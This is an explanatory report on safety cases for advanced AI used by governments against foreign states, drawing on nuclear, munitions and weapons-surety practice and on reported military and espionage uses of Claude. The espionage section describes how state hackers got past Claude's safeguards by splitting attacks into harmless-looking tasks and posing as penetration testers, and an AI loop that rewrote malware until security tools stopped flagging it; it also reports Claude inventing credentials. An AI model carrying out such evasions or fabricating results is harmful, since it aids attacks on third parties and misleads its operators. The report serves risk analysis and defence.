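# Government use of advanced AI against foreign powers: historical precedents and safety cases

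## What a safety case is, and what changes when a government is the operator

Governments use advanced AI models to spy on foreign powers, pick out military targets and break into computer networks. Suppose a company trains a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws and gives it to an intelligence agency. The agency uses the model to break into the network of a foreign ministry, which loses its secrets and perhaps some of its servers. The agency has the legal power to order the operation, the company knows the purpose and has agreed to it, and the model follows the agency's instructions.

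Before the handover, someone should explain why it is safe enough to go ahead. In nuclear power, aviation and defence, this explanation is often a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated way and setting. AI companies have recently taken up the idea. But most work on safety cases for AI assumes that harm comes from people the company wants to stop or from a model pursuing its own aims, and neither applies to the break-in at the ministry.

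### Where the practice comes from

Britain's nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. A 1957 fire in a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies had traditionally shown that a plant or vehicle was safe by showing that its design followed the rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the move away from this approach to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that rules did not push companies to think through how their own systems might fail. With a safety case, the reviewer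 starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the company has to make the argument that it is safe.

Armed forces use safety cases too. The UK Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it buys, including weapons. Evidence from 2014 suggests that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of flow chart that links claims to their support. Safety cases in AI date from about 2024. According to Feakins and colleagues, the developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has made them a research agenda.

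Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, though most practitioners think they are. At least one safety case failed badly. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, uses the term "paper safety" for what he found in the aircraft's safety case. The RAF had outsourced all of the work to the original manufacturers, who concluded that the aircraft was safe but left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in the work, and very few knew that the document existed.

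He lists other causes as well, from design choices in the 1960s to funding cuts, so nobody can say that the crews would have caught the fault. They were still the people who knew most about how the aircraft flew. British nuclear regulation now builds that point in. ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide that inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation work from, makes the organisation responsible for the site the owner of its case and expects the people who will use the case to help prepare it. (The guide is new. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced it as a replacement for two older ones.)

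In AI, by contrast, the company that trained the model writes the safety case. That may be adequate for a chatbot, because the company can watch how customers use it. But an intelligence agency has good reasons not to tell the company about its targets, methods or past accidents. The company is then in roughly the same position as the Nimrod's manufacturers, who wrote about an aircraft that somebody else flew.

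### Claims, sub-claims and evidence

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope fixes the system, the setting and the conditions under which the case holds. The objectives say what counts as safe enough. From these comes the top-level claim, the single statement that the whole case has to support. The author breaks it into smaller claims until each is small enough to check. A nuclear example in three lines, with a middle line adapted from ONR, might run:

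- Top-level claim: the reactor will not release a dangerous amount of radioactivity.
- Sub-claim: the fuel keeps its fission products sealed in, both in normal running and in the faults that engineers anticipate.
- Evidence: test results on the fuel, and calculations of how it behaves when it overheats.

A real case would have many sub-claims, and it would include the reasoning that connects them, which these three lines leave out. For example, it would have to explain why tests on a few fuel rods tell us anything about the thousands in the core. A good explanation also addresses defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. Feakins and colleagues complain that writers of AI safety cases skip this reasoning. In a published template for cyber risk that they cite, the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test results,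 with no argument in between.

They also complain more broadly that AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the final tests are only one step among many. In their view, a case for an AI model too often rests on the company having looked for problems at the end and found none. Buhl and colleagues want developers to keep checking after release whether the case's assumptions still hold, for instance whether the model still refuses harmful requests as often as predicted. A government customer makes the problem worse because, if the agency runs the model on a classified network, the company may never see the data needed for these checks.

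The usual way to define "safe enough" is to set a risk threshold, a level of expected harm above which nobody should deploy the system. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give 0.1% as the acceptable chance of a catastrophe over the deployment period, where a catastrophe could mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. If that period is a year, the second figure is ten thousand times as high as the first. Both figures are illustrations that neither paper defends, but a gap that wide suggests that "safe enough" has no settled meaning for AI yet.

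Other industries often use two thresholds instead of one. Risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable, and risk below the lower one requires no further action. Between the two, the company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British law means taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

### Four families of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make into four categories, and most later work on AI safety cases uses these categories.

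An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. Testers work out how someone might cause the harm, design stand-in tasks that any such attempt would require, train the model on those tasks, and show that it still fails. A control argument is that the model might be able to cause the harm if left alone, but outside measures, such as monitoring or a cut-off internet connection, prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm even in its actual setting, but will not because it reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument is for systems too complicated for people to assess, and relies on the judgment of AI advisers whose reliability somebody must already have established.

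Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models grow stronger. All four families of argument, however, require the developer to first write down which outcomes are unacceptable. The developer then argues that those outcomes will not happen. For a chatbot, one obvious entry is "the model helps someone break into a government network," but the intelligence agency's model is meant to do exactly that.

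### Misuse, and whose wishes count

The developer is the organisation that trained the model. This is nearly always a private company today, though Buhl and colleagues note that it could be a government. The operator is the organisation that runs the model and sets its tasks, here usually a government agency. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse, running classifiers that flag dangerous conversations, and banning accounts. A helpful-only model is a version trained to answer every request, so an agency that wants a model to produce working attacks has an obvious reason to ask for one.

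That leaves misuse and misalignment, whose definitions matter here. The fullest published account of both is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It defines misuse as a user deliberately using an AI system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer", and misalignment as the AI system itself knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. It adds two more areas of risk. Mistakes are harms that the system did not know it would cause and that the developer did not intend. Structural risks are harms that nobody intends and that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems.

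An approved attack, such as the break-in at the foreign ministry, falls outside all four categories. The agency means to do harm, but the developer has agreed, so it is not misuse. It is not misalignment, because the model is doing what both of them want. The damage is intended, so it is not a mistake. Nor is it structural, since particular officials ordered it.

Some consequences of a state cyber operation do fit DeepMind's categories. If the attack code spreads to a hospital that nobody meant to attack, that is a mistake in DeepMind's sense, and Shah and colleagues name military applications as one of two settings where mistakes could do severe harm. If many such operations slowly upset the balance between rival states, the harm looks structural, and they list easier deniable attacks using AI as a possible structural risk. Their scheme can therefore cover harm to third parties (people and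 systems that are neither the operator nor its intended target) and to peace in general, but not harm to the target.

The same break-in at the ministry can also count as misuse or not, depending on what the company permits. Suppose a hacker working for the agency uses the model through an ordinary customer account, against the company's rules. A month later the company signs an agreement that permits the work, and the hacker runs the same attack on the same servers. Under DeepMind's definition, only the first attack is misuse.

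Shah and colleagues say that their four areas of risk are not exhaustive. They grouped together risks that call for similar countermeasures, and a company does need different tools to keep out an intruder than to work with a customer. But a safety case built on the misuse category alone would not cover an agency to which the company has chosen to give access. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of misuse case, one arguing that the model lacks the dangerous capability and the other that the safeguards have held up against determined testers. Both are about keeping a capability away from bad actors.

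Definitions based only on outcomes avoid this gap but have a different problem. Clymer and colleagues count a catastrophe as caused by an AI system if it would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement, regardless of who wanted it. By that test, a large enough attack on a foreign power grid counts as a catastrophe even if every official involved approved it. Whoever writes the safety case must then decide whether to include the intended damage. If it is included, a model that is more effective at its job will have a weaker safety case. If it is excluded, the safety case can be accurate and still omit the largest harm that anyone expects. Safety cases for weapons raise the same problem, and neither answer is obviously right for every kind of operation.

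When the government trains the model itself, it is both developer and operator, so no harm it orders can go against the developer's intent. Misuse then includes only what rogue employees or people who steal the model do with it.

### Three situations

Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish three situations that differ in what the developer wants and what it can do about it.

Foreign abuse is when a foreign state uses a commercial model against the wishes of the company that sells it, typically through accounts that hide who controls them. Shah and colleagues cite reports from 2024 of state-affiliated groups using generative AI in their cyber operations. This fits DeepMind's definition of misuse. The company runs the model on its own computers with its safeguards on, and it can close the accounts it finds. Existing AI safety cases fit this situation reasonably well, even though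 a state is more patient and better funded than most opponents.

In consented use, as in the opening example, a government runs the model with the developer's agreement, perhaps in a helpful-only version and perhaps on its own machines. The agency is not misusing the model as long as it keeps to what the developer agreed to. The safeguards may be off because both sides wanted that, and a safety case that relies on them would then describe a different product from the one the agency received.

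Use over objection is when a government uses the model although the developer has refused or withdrawn consent. The government might rely on a legal order, buy access through a contractor, or keep a copy it already has. This is misuse under DeepMind's definition, which depends on the developer's wishes. It can also be authorised use, meaning use ordered by someone with the legal power to do so. Clymer and colleagues give an example of what a developer might assume about the deployment setting, which is that companies with access to fine-tuning, the further training that can strip out a model's refusals, will follow the terms of service. A developer cannot assume this of a government that has already overruled it.

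A single deployment can move from one situation to another. An agency might get a model for translating intercepted messages, with the developer's consent, and two years later use it to write attack code, which the developer never agreed to. The model and the operator are the same as before, and if the work is secret, the developer may not learn about the new use.

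## What governments have used AI for against foreign powers

On 3 January 2026, US special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Six weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the forces had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, during the operation. The United States went to war with Iran within weeks, and the same newspaper reported that the US had used Claude there too. In both cases, the government seems to have used a commercial model against a foreign power while under contract with the developer. Neither case is well documented, and most of the detailed evidence about AI and foreign powers concerns hackers whom an AI company caught on its own platform.

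### The raid on Venezuela

In late 2024, Anthropic made Claude available on a platform cleared for information up to "secret" and run by Palantir, a data company that works for the US Defense Department. According to Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, this made Claude the first large language model known to run inside classified systems. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

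Claude's role in the raid is much less clear. Unnamed sources told the Journal that the military had used Claude through Palantir, according to the text of the story in To Vima. The Defense Department declined to comment. Reuters said in *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the story. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted by WRGA News, would not comment on the use of Claude or any other model "for any specific operation, classified or otherwise".

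The best on-record evidence comes from Emil Michael, a Pentagon official. After the raid, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used its AI, a question the company calls routine. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael recalled his alarm on a podcast, where he wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one" and left American troops at risk. His worry makes most sense if Claude had mattered in the raid. But he did not describe Claude's job, which could have been anything from summarising documents to picking out buildings to hit, and a safety case would treat those two jobs very differently.

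Anthropic would have had no reason to ask a contractor if it could have seen for itself how its model was being used. This looks like an example of the possibility raised in the previous section, that a developer might not learn what an agency does with its model.

Forces News reports that US Cyber Command also took part in the raid, and that President Trump claimed US forces had turned off the lights in Caracas. It is unknown whether an AI model helped with that.

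### The strikes on Iran

The strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026. The Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). The sources were again anonymous, and Firstpost notes that Central Command declined to discuss specific systems.

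In a more specific account carried by The News, three people familiar with the system told the Washington Post that Claude was embedded in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. Maven used classified data from satellites and other surveillance to propose and rank targets. The Soufan Center (2026) also placed Claude inside Maven, but it inferred this from the Venezuela reports and Palantir's known ties to the Pentagon. That inference is sensible, but it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

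The evidence about Maven itself is firmer. At a Palantir conference on 12 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how it was used in Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said it collected enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications, and combined them into one picture of the battlefield. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed.

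CSIS's tenfold figure compares having Maven with not having it, and Claude is only one part of what Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls "a much larger system". A safety case needs the uplift, meaning the extra harm expected with the model compared with the same world without it. Isolating Claude's contribution would require comparing Maven with Claude to Maven without it.

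The first day may also have been unusual. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association, or about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's pace. Planners had probably prepared many of the early targets before the war, and the number of strikes depends on aircraft and missiles as well as software.

The White House claimed that every target was a legitimate military one, but the New York Times and others reported the destruction of civilian facilities. Critics blamed overreliance on AI. They may be right, but it would be hard to prove for any single strike. When Airwars asked the US military about a death connected with its February 2024 strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, a spokesperson replied that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. If the operator cannot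 tell afterwards, a developer with no access to the network certainly can't. If a safety case depends on learning from accidents, the operator would therefore need to log which targets the model proposed and what the human reviewers did with them.

On the public facts, this looks like consented use, though it is not obvious which of the three situations from the previous section applies. The day before the strikes, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. But Anthropic itself had not withdrawn the model, and proposing targets for people to approve falls outside both of the uses it refused.

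Anthropic's general usage policy bars using Claude to facilitate violence and restricts "battlefield management applications", according to Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. Anthropic says its government customers must follow its policies, so it may not have consented to everything Central Command did with Claude. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that has analysed the dispute, concedes that outsiders still don't know exactly how the Pentagon has used Claude.

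### Israel's target lists and the NSA's plans

Press reports describe two Israeli military systems, Lavender and Gospel, as using AI to generate very long lists of targets, which a human operator reviews for approval before any strike. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that this automates "essentially, the targeting element" even though it falls outside a strict definition of an autonomous weapon. In his view, how carefully the operator checks each name or building is a separate question.

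A safety case might include the sub-claim "a human approves every target", which could be true even if the approval does very little. An officer who has a day to review a thousand targets has less than a minute and a half for each, even working all 24 hours. Evidence for the sub-claim would have to cover the time spent per target, what the officer can see besides the machine's suggestion, and how often the officer rejects a target.

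Lavender and Gospel also fit none of the three situations if the Israeli military built them itself, because no separate developer could have given or refused consent.

In August 2026 a top official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models, though the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. In September the NSA planned to have AI help analysts search large stores of data, and its cybersecurity chief said that tasks taking days or weeks would go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). A week later DiMolfetta (2026, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China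 and cyber centers*) reported that an overhaul of the agency would create five mission centres, starting in October.

These plans are better attested than anything Claude did in Venezuela because the statements about them are on the record. But they are only plans, and don't establish that the NSA has used a particular model against a particular country. A company could also agree to let the agency test a model without permitting its use in operations, but the organisation doing the testing is a spy agency with an obvious use for a model that tests well.

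### Two espionage campaigns that Anthropic caught

The evidence is much more detailed when a company describes a user it has banned. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

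The hackers had built a framework around Claude that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Several copies of Claude worked on these jobs, and each job looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences. A typical break-in went like this:

1. A person chose the target.
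2. Claude mapped the target's systems, found a weakness and wrote code to exploit it.
3. A person read Claude's report and approved the attack.
4. Claude broke in, collected passwords and used them to reach other machines.
5. Claude copied data and sorted it by its value as intelligence, and a person approved what to take.

In one example from the first stages, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work across the campaign. It bases this on the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several operations per second, far more than a person could manage.

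That number may overstate Claude's share of the work, because Anthropic cannot see what the hackers did by hand or with another company's model. It also does not measure how much AI added to what the hackers could do. A well-funded state group could presumably have attacked some of the same organisations without AI, perhaps more slowly, and Anthropic does not estimate how many.

Claude also made things up. It sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. For a safety case, these errors are evidence of a different kind of risk, because an agency that acts on a false report about who owns a server may attack the wrong server.

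Anthropic attributed the campaign to China with "high confidence" (Fortune, 2025), but in its account it does not explain how it reached that conclusion or name the victims, so outsiders are mostly relying on Anthropic's own assessment.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September threat report covering the previous nine months, gives more detail about the company's second large case, a Russian-aligned espionage campaign. The hackers attacked ministries, embassies, defence bodies and drone companies, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They used AI at every stage to build lists of people to target, set up servers for fake login pages, run commands on victims' computers and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

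The most novel part was a repair loop. AI agents checked whether security products had started to recognise the group's malware. If so, the agents rewrote the malware and retested it until the products no longer flagged it. Defenders normally slow attackers down by publishing a description of the malware, because the attackers then have to develop a new version. According to Anthropic, the loop in theory removes much of that delay.

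In the confirmed thefts, the hackers took mail from at least eight organisations in one operation, exported mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, writes that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's own count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning or scanning.

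The group also harmed many people it was not targeting. To reach travelling officials and drone makers, it broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. It sent the traffic of guests who connected through those companies to its own servers, whether or not they were targets. In a separate break-in at a North African government agency, the group stole more than 300,000 national identity records. A safety case would count the hotel guests, and probably the people in those records, as third parties. An agency with full legal authority and the developer's approval could harm the same kinds of people with the same methods.

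Anthropic is more cautious about attribution this time. It says its findings are "consistent with" public reporting that links the hackers to a group called Midnight Blizzard. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the US government has tied that group to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Linking these accounts to the Russian state therefore relies on two separate judgements. The account of the hotel attacks has some outside support, since Microsoft had described the same method in July.

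### Google's findings, and the problem of attribution

Google has reported similar activity. In November 2026 it described an AI hacking tool used in a break-in in the US aerospace sector, according to *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Google also said that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI platforms to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks. Reports from a second company make it less likely that the pattern is specific to Anthropic's customers or to how Anthropic looks for abuse.

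But Chinese hackers do not always work for the Chinese government. Otto describes another case from Anthropic's September report, in which a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search for software flaws around the clock. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown in a month. A few years ago, investigators might have taken that output as a sign of a state programme. Anthropic now says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an attack. If that is right, AI is weakening one of the clues people use to decide whether a case counts as government use.

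### Britain's acknowledgement

In a November 2026 interview, Sky News asked General Sir Rob Magowan, who commands Britain's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, whether Britain's National Cyber Force carries out its own attacks. He said "Absolutely" and added that the country had been open about it. Matthews (2026), in the Newsweek article *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open*, presents this as confirmation of operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, though Magowan's quoted words are a little less direct. He said that the four countries threatened Britain and should expect "a cost" for their own cyber operations, and he declined to identify any British ones.

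The statement was not entirely new. John Healey, then defence secretary, had already answered "Yes" when asked whether the ministry was building up its capacity to attack hostile states, according to The Week's *How will the MoD's new cyber command unit work?* The force has £5 billion committed through 2030 and says it runs operations every day (Martin, 2026, *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force*).

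Neither the remarks by Magowan that Matthews quotes nor Martin's article about the new headquarters mentions AI. It would be surprising if a well-funded hacking unit in 2026 made no use of AI, but that is a guess based on what such a unit would want. States were attacking each other's computers long before these models existed, as the US and Israel did with the Stuxnet worm against Iran's nuclear programme. Britain's statement is therefore good evidence that a democratic government conducts offensive cyber operations, but not evidence of whether it uses AI in them.

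### Why the record leans towards foreign abuse

Most of the detailed cases of AI-assisted hacking above involve China or Russia using American companies' platforms, but this count depends heavily on who can see an operation and is free to describe it.

When a foreign state abuses a commercial model, the developer has the logs and can publish them without breaking any secrecy law. Anthropic says it publishes because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse. That may well be sincere, but a report about catching spies also makes the company look vigilant. Anthropic chooses which cases to include. Its September report covers "the most notable and novel" activity it found, all from operations it had already disrupted, and omits campaigns it missed.

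With consented use, the people who know the most work for the agency or hold a security clearance. Anthropic will not discuss specific operations, and the National Cyber Force says that disclosure would undermine the effects of its covert work. The reports on Venezuela and Iran came from anonymous sources while the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over their contract. Without that fight, we would quite possibly have heard nothing. Jason Healey, a former White House director of cyber policy, suggested to Newsweek that when governments do talk about cyber operations, they do so partly so that commands can get bigger budgets.

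An American company's logs also wouldn't show a state using its own country's models, such as a Chinese agency running a Chinese model on its own computers. The September report, as Otto describes it, accuses the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude and passing off its answers as their own. The forwarded material included surveillance footage of a tracked person, from a user who probably belonged to China's army. Anthropic saw this use of a Chinese service only because of the alleged forwarding, which the user presumably didn't know about.

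Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose that governments run 100 AI-assisted operations against foreign powers in a year, of which 20 are foreign abuse and 80 are consented use. If companies catch and publish half of the foreign abuse, the public learns of 10 cases. If one in 40 cases of consented use leaks, the public learns of 2. In the public record, foreign abuse then looks five times as common as consented use, when it is really a quarter as common. Nobody can correct the record this way, because the true rates are unknown. But the example shows why a reviewer should not accept "there are few known cases" as evidence that consented use is rare or goes well.

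The published cases are skewed in their details as well as their number. The hackers in the 2025 campaign had to deceive Claude, disguise their tasks and avoid detection. An agency running a helpful-only model on its own network would not have to do any of this. The cyber cases in the September 2026 report also involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not its more capable Mythos-class models. So the published cases probably understate what a willing developer's best model could do for an agency. They may be a better guide to errors such as invented passwords, since removing a model's refusals does not obviously make it more accurate.

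The table below shows which of the three situations each case fits, where there is enough evidence to tell. No case is clearly use over objection, though the strikes on Iran come closest.

| Case | Type of use | Situation | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raid on Venezuela, January 2026 | Military operation | Consented use, if the reports are right | What Claude did, and whether it affected the outcome |
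| Strikes on Iran, from 28 February 2026 | Intelligence assessment, targeting, battle simulation | Probably consented use, perhaps beyond what Anthropic had agreed to | Claude's share of Maven's work, and whether it contributed to mistaken strikes |
| Lavender and Gospel, Israel | Generating target lists | None of the three, if the military is also the developer | How carefully people check the targets |
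| NSA plans, August–September 2026 | Intelligence analysis and access to models | Consented use, if companies agree | Which companies take part, and whether testing leads to operational use |
| Chinese state-sponsored campaign, 2025 | Cyber espionage | Foreign abuse | Who the victims were, the basis for the attribution, and any work done outside Claude |
| Russian-aligned campaign, 2025–26 | Cyber espionage | Foreign abuse | Whether the SVR directed it, and how many of the 20-plus organisations lost data |
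| Chinese and North Korean hackers, reported by Google in November 2026 | Cyber espionage and impersonation | Foreign abuse, where states directed the hackers and the models were commercial | How much the AI added to each operation |
| Britain's National Cyber Force, acknowledged in November 2026 | Offensive cyber operations | Cannot be assigned without evidence of AI use | Whether the force uses AI, which models, and against whom |

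## How safety cases for weapons treat intended harm

Engineers have to argue that shells and nuclear warheads are safe even though these weapons exist to do damage. Their safety cases must therefore settle whose harm counts, a question that doesn't arise for a reactor because nobody runs one to release radioactivity. British munitions rules and American nuclear standards treat intended harm in much the same way. They exclude the harm a weapon does to its target on proper orders and are strict about nearly everything else. A safety case for a government's AI model could take the same approach, although models differ from warheads in important ways.

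### British munitions: the gun crew counts, the target does not

The Ministry of Defence's *DSA 02.OME Defence Ordnance, Munitions and Explosives Regulations* (2026) cover munitions from small-arms cartridges to missiles. Each munition needs a safety case that addresses the risks to defence personnel, third parties, materiel (military equipment and supplies) and the environment. The Defence OME Safety Regulator's *DSA 03-OME Part 1 (JSP 520)* (2019), an older code of practice, gives the same list.

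The list does not mention the enemy. It doesn't explicitly exclude them either, and someone could argue that enemy soldiers are third parties. But the ministry would then have to make its shells as harmless to those soldiers as it reasonably could, even though its own regulations define a weapon as something that incapacitates, degrades or destroys a target.

The 2019 code sorts the hazards that come from the explosive itself into four groups:

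- **Intrinsic hazards** come from the explosive while it sits undisturbed, such as toxicity or a build-up of gas.
- **External and internal hazards** could set the explosive off or damage the firing chain. Examples are stray radio signals, a drop, heat or a bullet.
- **Hazardous consequences of initiation** are the blast, fragments, noise and fumes when the explosive goes off, whether or not anyone intended it to.
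- **Post-launch and dynamic hazards** include loss of guidance, ricochets and shells that burst too early.

The 2026 regulations rearrange these into five headings that cover similar ground.

The safety case covers a shell fired on purpose. It would include a gunner deafened by the shot and a farmer hit by a ricochet, but not the crew of the tank the gunner was aiming at.

Harm to a family living next door to the target is harder to classify. If the guidance fails and the missile hits their house, that is a post-launch hazard. If the missile hits the right building and the blast kills them anyway, the munition has worked properly, and their deaths are a matter for the commanders who chose the target and the lawyers who advised them. An AI model that proposes targets influences that choice, so the author of its safety case can't so easily leave the risk to the family for others to assess.

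For the risks that do count, the ministry must show that each is either "broadly acceptable" or both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Suppose better packaging would prevent one expected death over the life of a stockpile. The ministry would almost certainly have to buy it for £200,000, but could decline if it cost £2 billion, because that cost would probably be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The remaining risk must also be tolerable, so a very dangerous munition can fail the test even after the ministry has taken every sensible precaution.

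The regulator can grant a temporary waiver to keep an operation going, but the officials responsible for the activity have to accept the risk themselves, in a written statement. This seems a good rule to borrow for AI, where a developer and an agency could each assume that the other had accepted the risk.

### Nuclear weapons: the same launch can be safe or unsafe

Surety is the US term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), reissued that December, sets four standards:

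1. A weapon in an accident, or one that a crew has jettisoned, must not produce a nuclear explosion.
2. Nobody may deliberately arm, launch or release a weapon, except under emergency war orders or "when directed by competent authority".
3. A weapon must not arm, launch or release inadvertently, either in normal conditions or in any credible abnormal ones.
4. Nobody may gain unauthorised access, physical or digital, that could lead to the loss or unauthorised use of a weapon.

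The department uses "prevent" for all four and defines it as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will never happen.

The second standard concerns who gave the order, and only the president can order the use of a nuclear weapon. A launch that kills a million people complies with all four standards if the president ordered it, but breaks at least one if a rogue crew carried it out on its own. Under what people in the field call the "always/never rule," the weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never go off otherwise.

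The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons, gives the numbers that designers have to meet:

| Condition | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | One in a billion, per weapon lifetime, of a premature nuclear detonation |
| An accident or other abnormal environment | One in a million, per accident or exposure, of a premature nuclear detonation |
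| The high explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash | One in a million of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT |

The first two limits apply only until the weapon receives the signals that enable it, because after that the operator wants a nuclear explosion.

*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. If each had involved one weapon that just met the accident limit, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been about 1 in 31,000. The real chance was probably much higher for some of the early sealed weapons. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of them. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*,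 a single low-voltage switch prevented the detonation, and investigators later found several cases where crews had flown with that type of switch in the wrong position.

Safety features also met resistance. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety of the whole weapon, proposed an extra switch for missile warheads. The Army objected that the switch might stop the weapon from working. The Pentagon official who worried that Claude might refuse a task in the next fight had much the same complaint. Only half the stockpile had the modern safety design by 1990, more than two decades after engineers first recommended it.

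Some weapons also have a permissive action link, a device that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. It protects against a thief or a rogue officer, but it doesn't stop people who have the code from carrying out a reckless order. A developer could build something similar for AI by encrypting a model so that it runs only with a key. If the agency holds the key, this protects against theft but gives the developer no control over how the agency uses the model.

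### How to defend a one-in-a-million claim

No laboratory could confirm these figures by testing. By a standard statistical rule, if *n* tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so confirming a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Wolfgang gives a lower number of tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, but even that is more than anyone would make for the weapons themselves.

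In the late 1960s, a safety group at Sandia concluded that too few weapons had been through accidents to calculate a meaningful rate. Its engineers started burning and breaking components instead, and found that many of their assumptions were wrong. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched. The group kept a "burned board room" to show visiting officials what fires did to safety components.

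The design that came out of this work limits how much anyone needs to know about the next accident:

1. A barrier surrounds the parts that can cause a detonation and keeps electrical energy out.
2. A switch called a stronglink is the only way through. It opens on a complicated pattern of pulses that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to reproduce, and a wrong pattern locks it shut. At least one pattern has to come from a person, because the weapon does not store it.
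3. A weaklink is a part that the weapon needs in order to explode and that breaks easily, for instance by melting. A fire hot enough to destroy the barrier or the stronglink has already ruined the weaklink, so the weapon can no longer detonate.

Designers then put several such subsystems in series and multiply their failure probabilities. Two that each fail once in a thousand times give a combined probability of one in a million, and three give one in a billion. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a thousand takes only about 3,000 tests without a failure, which is expensive but possible.

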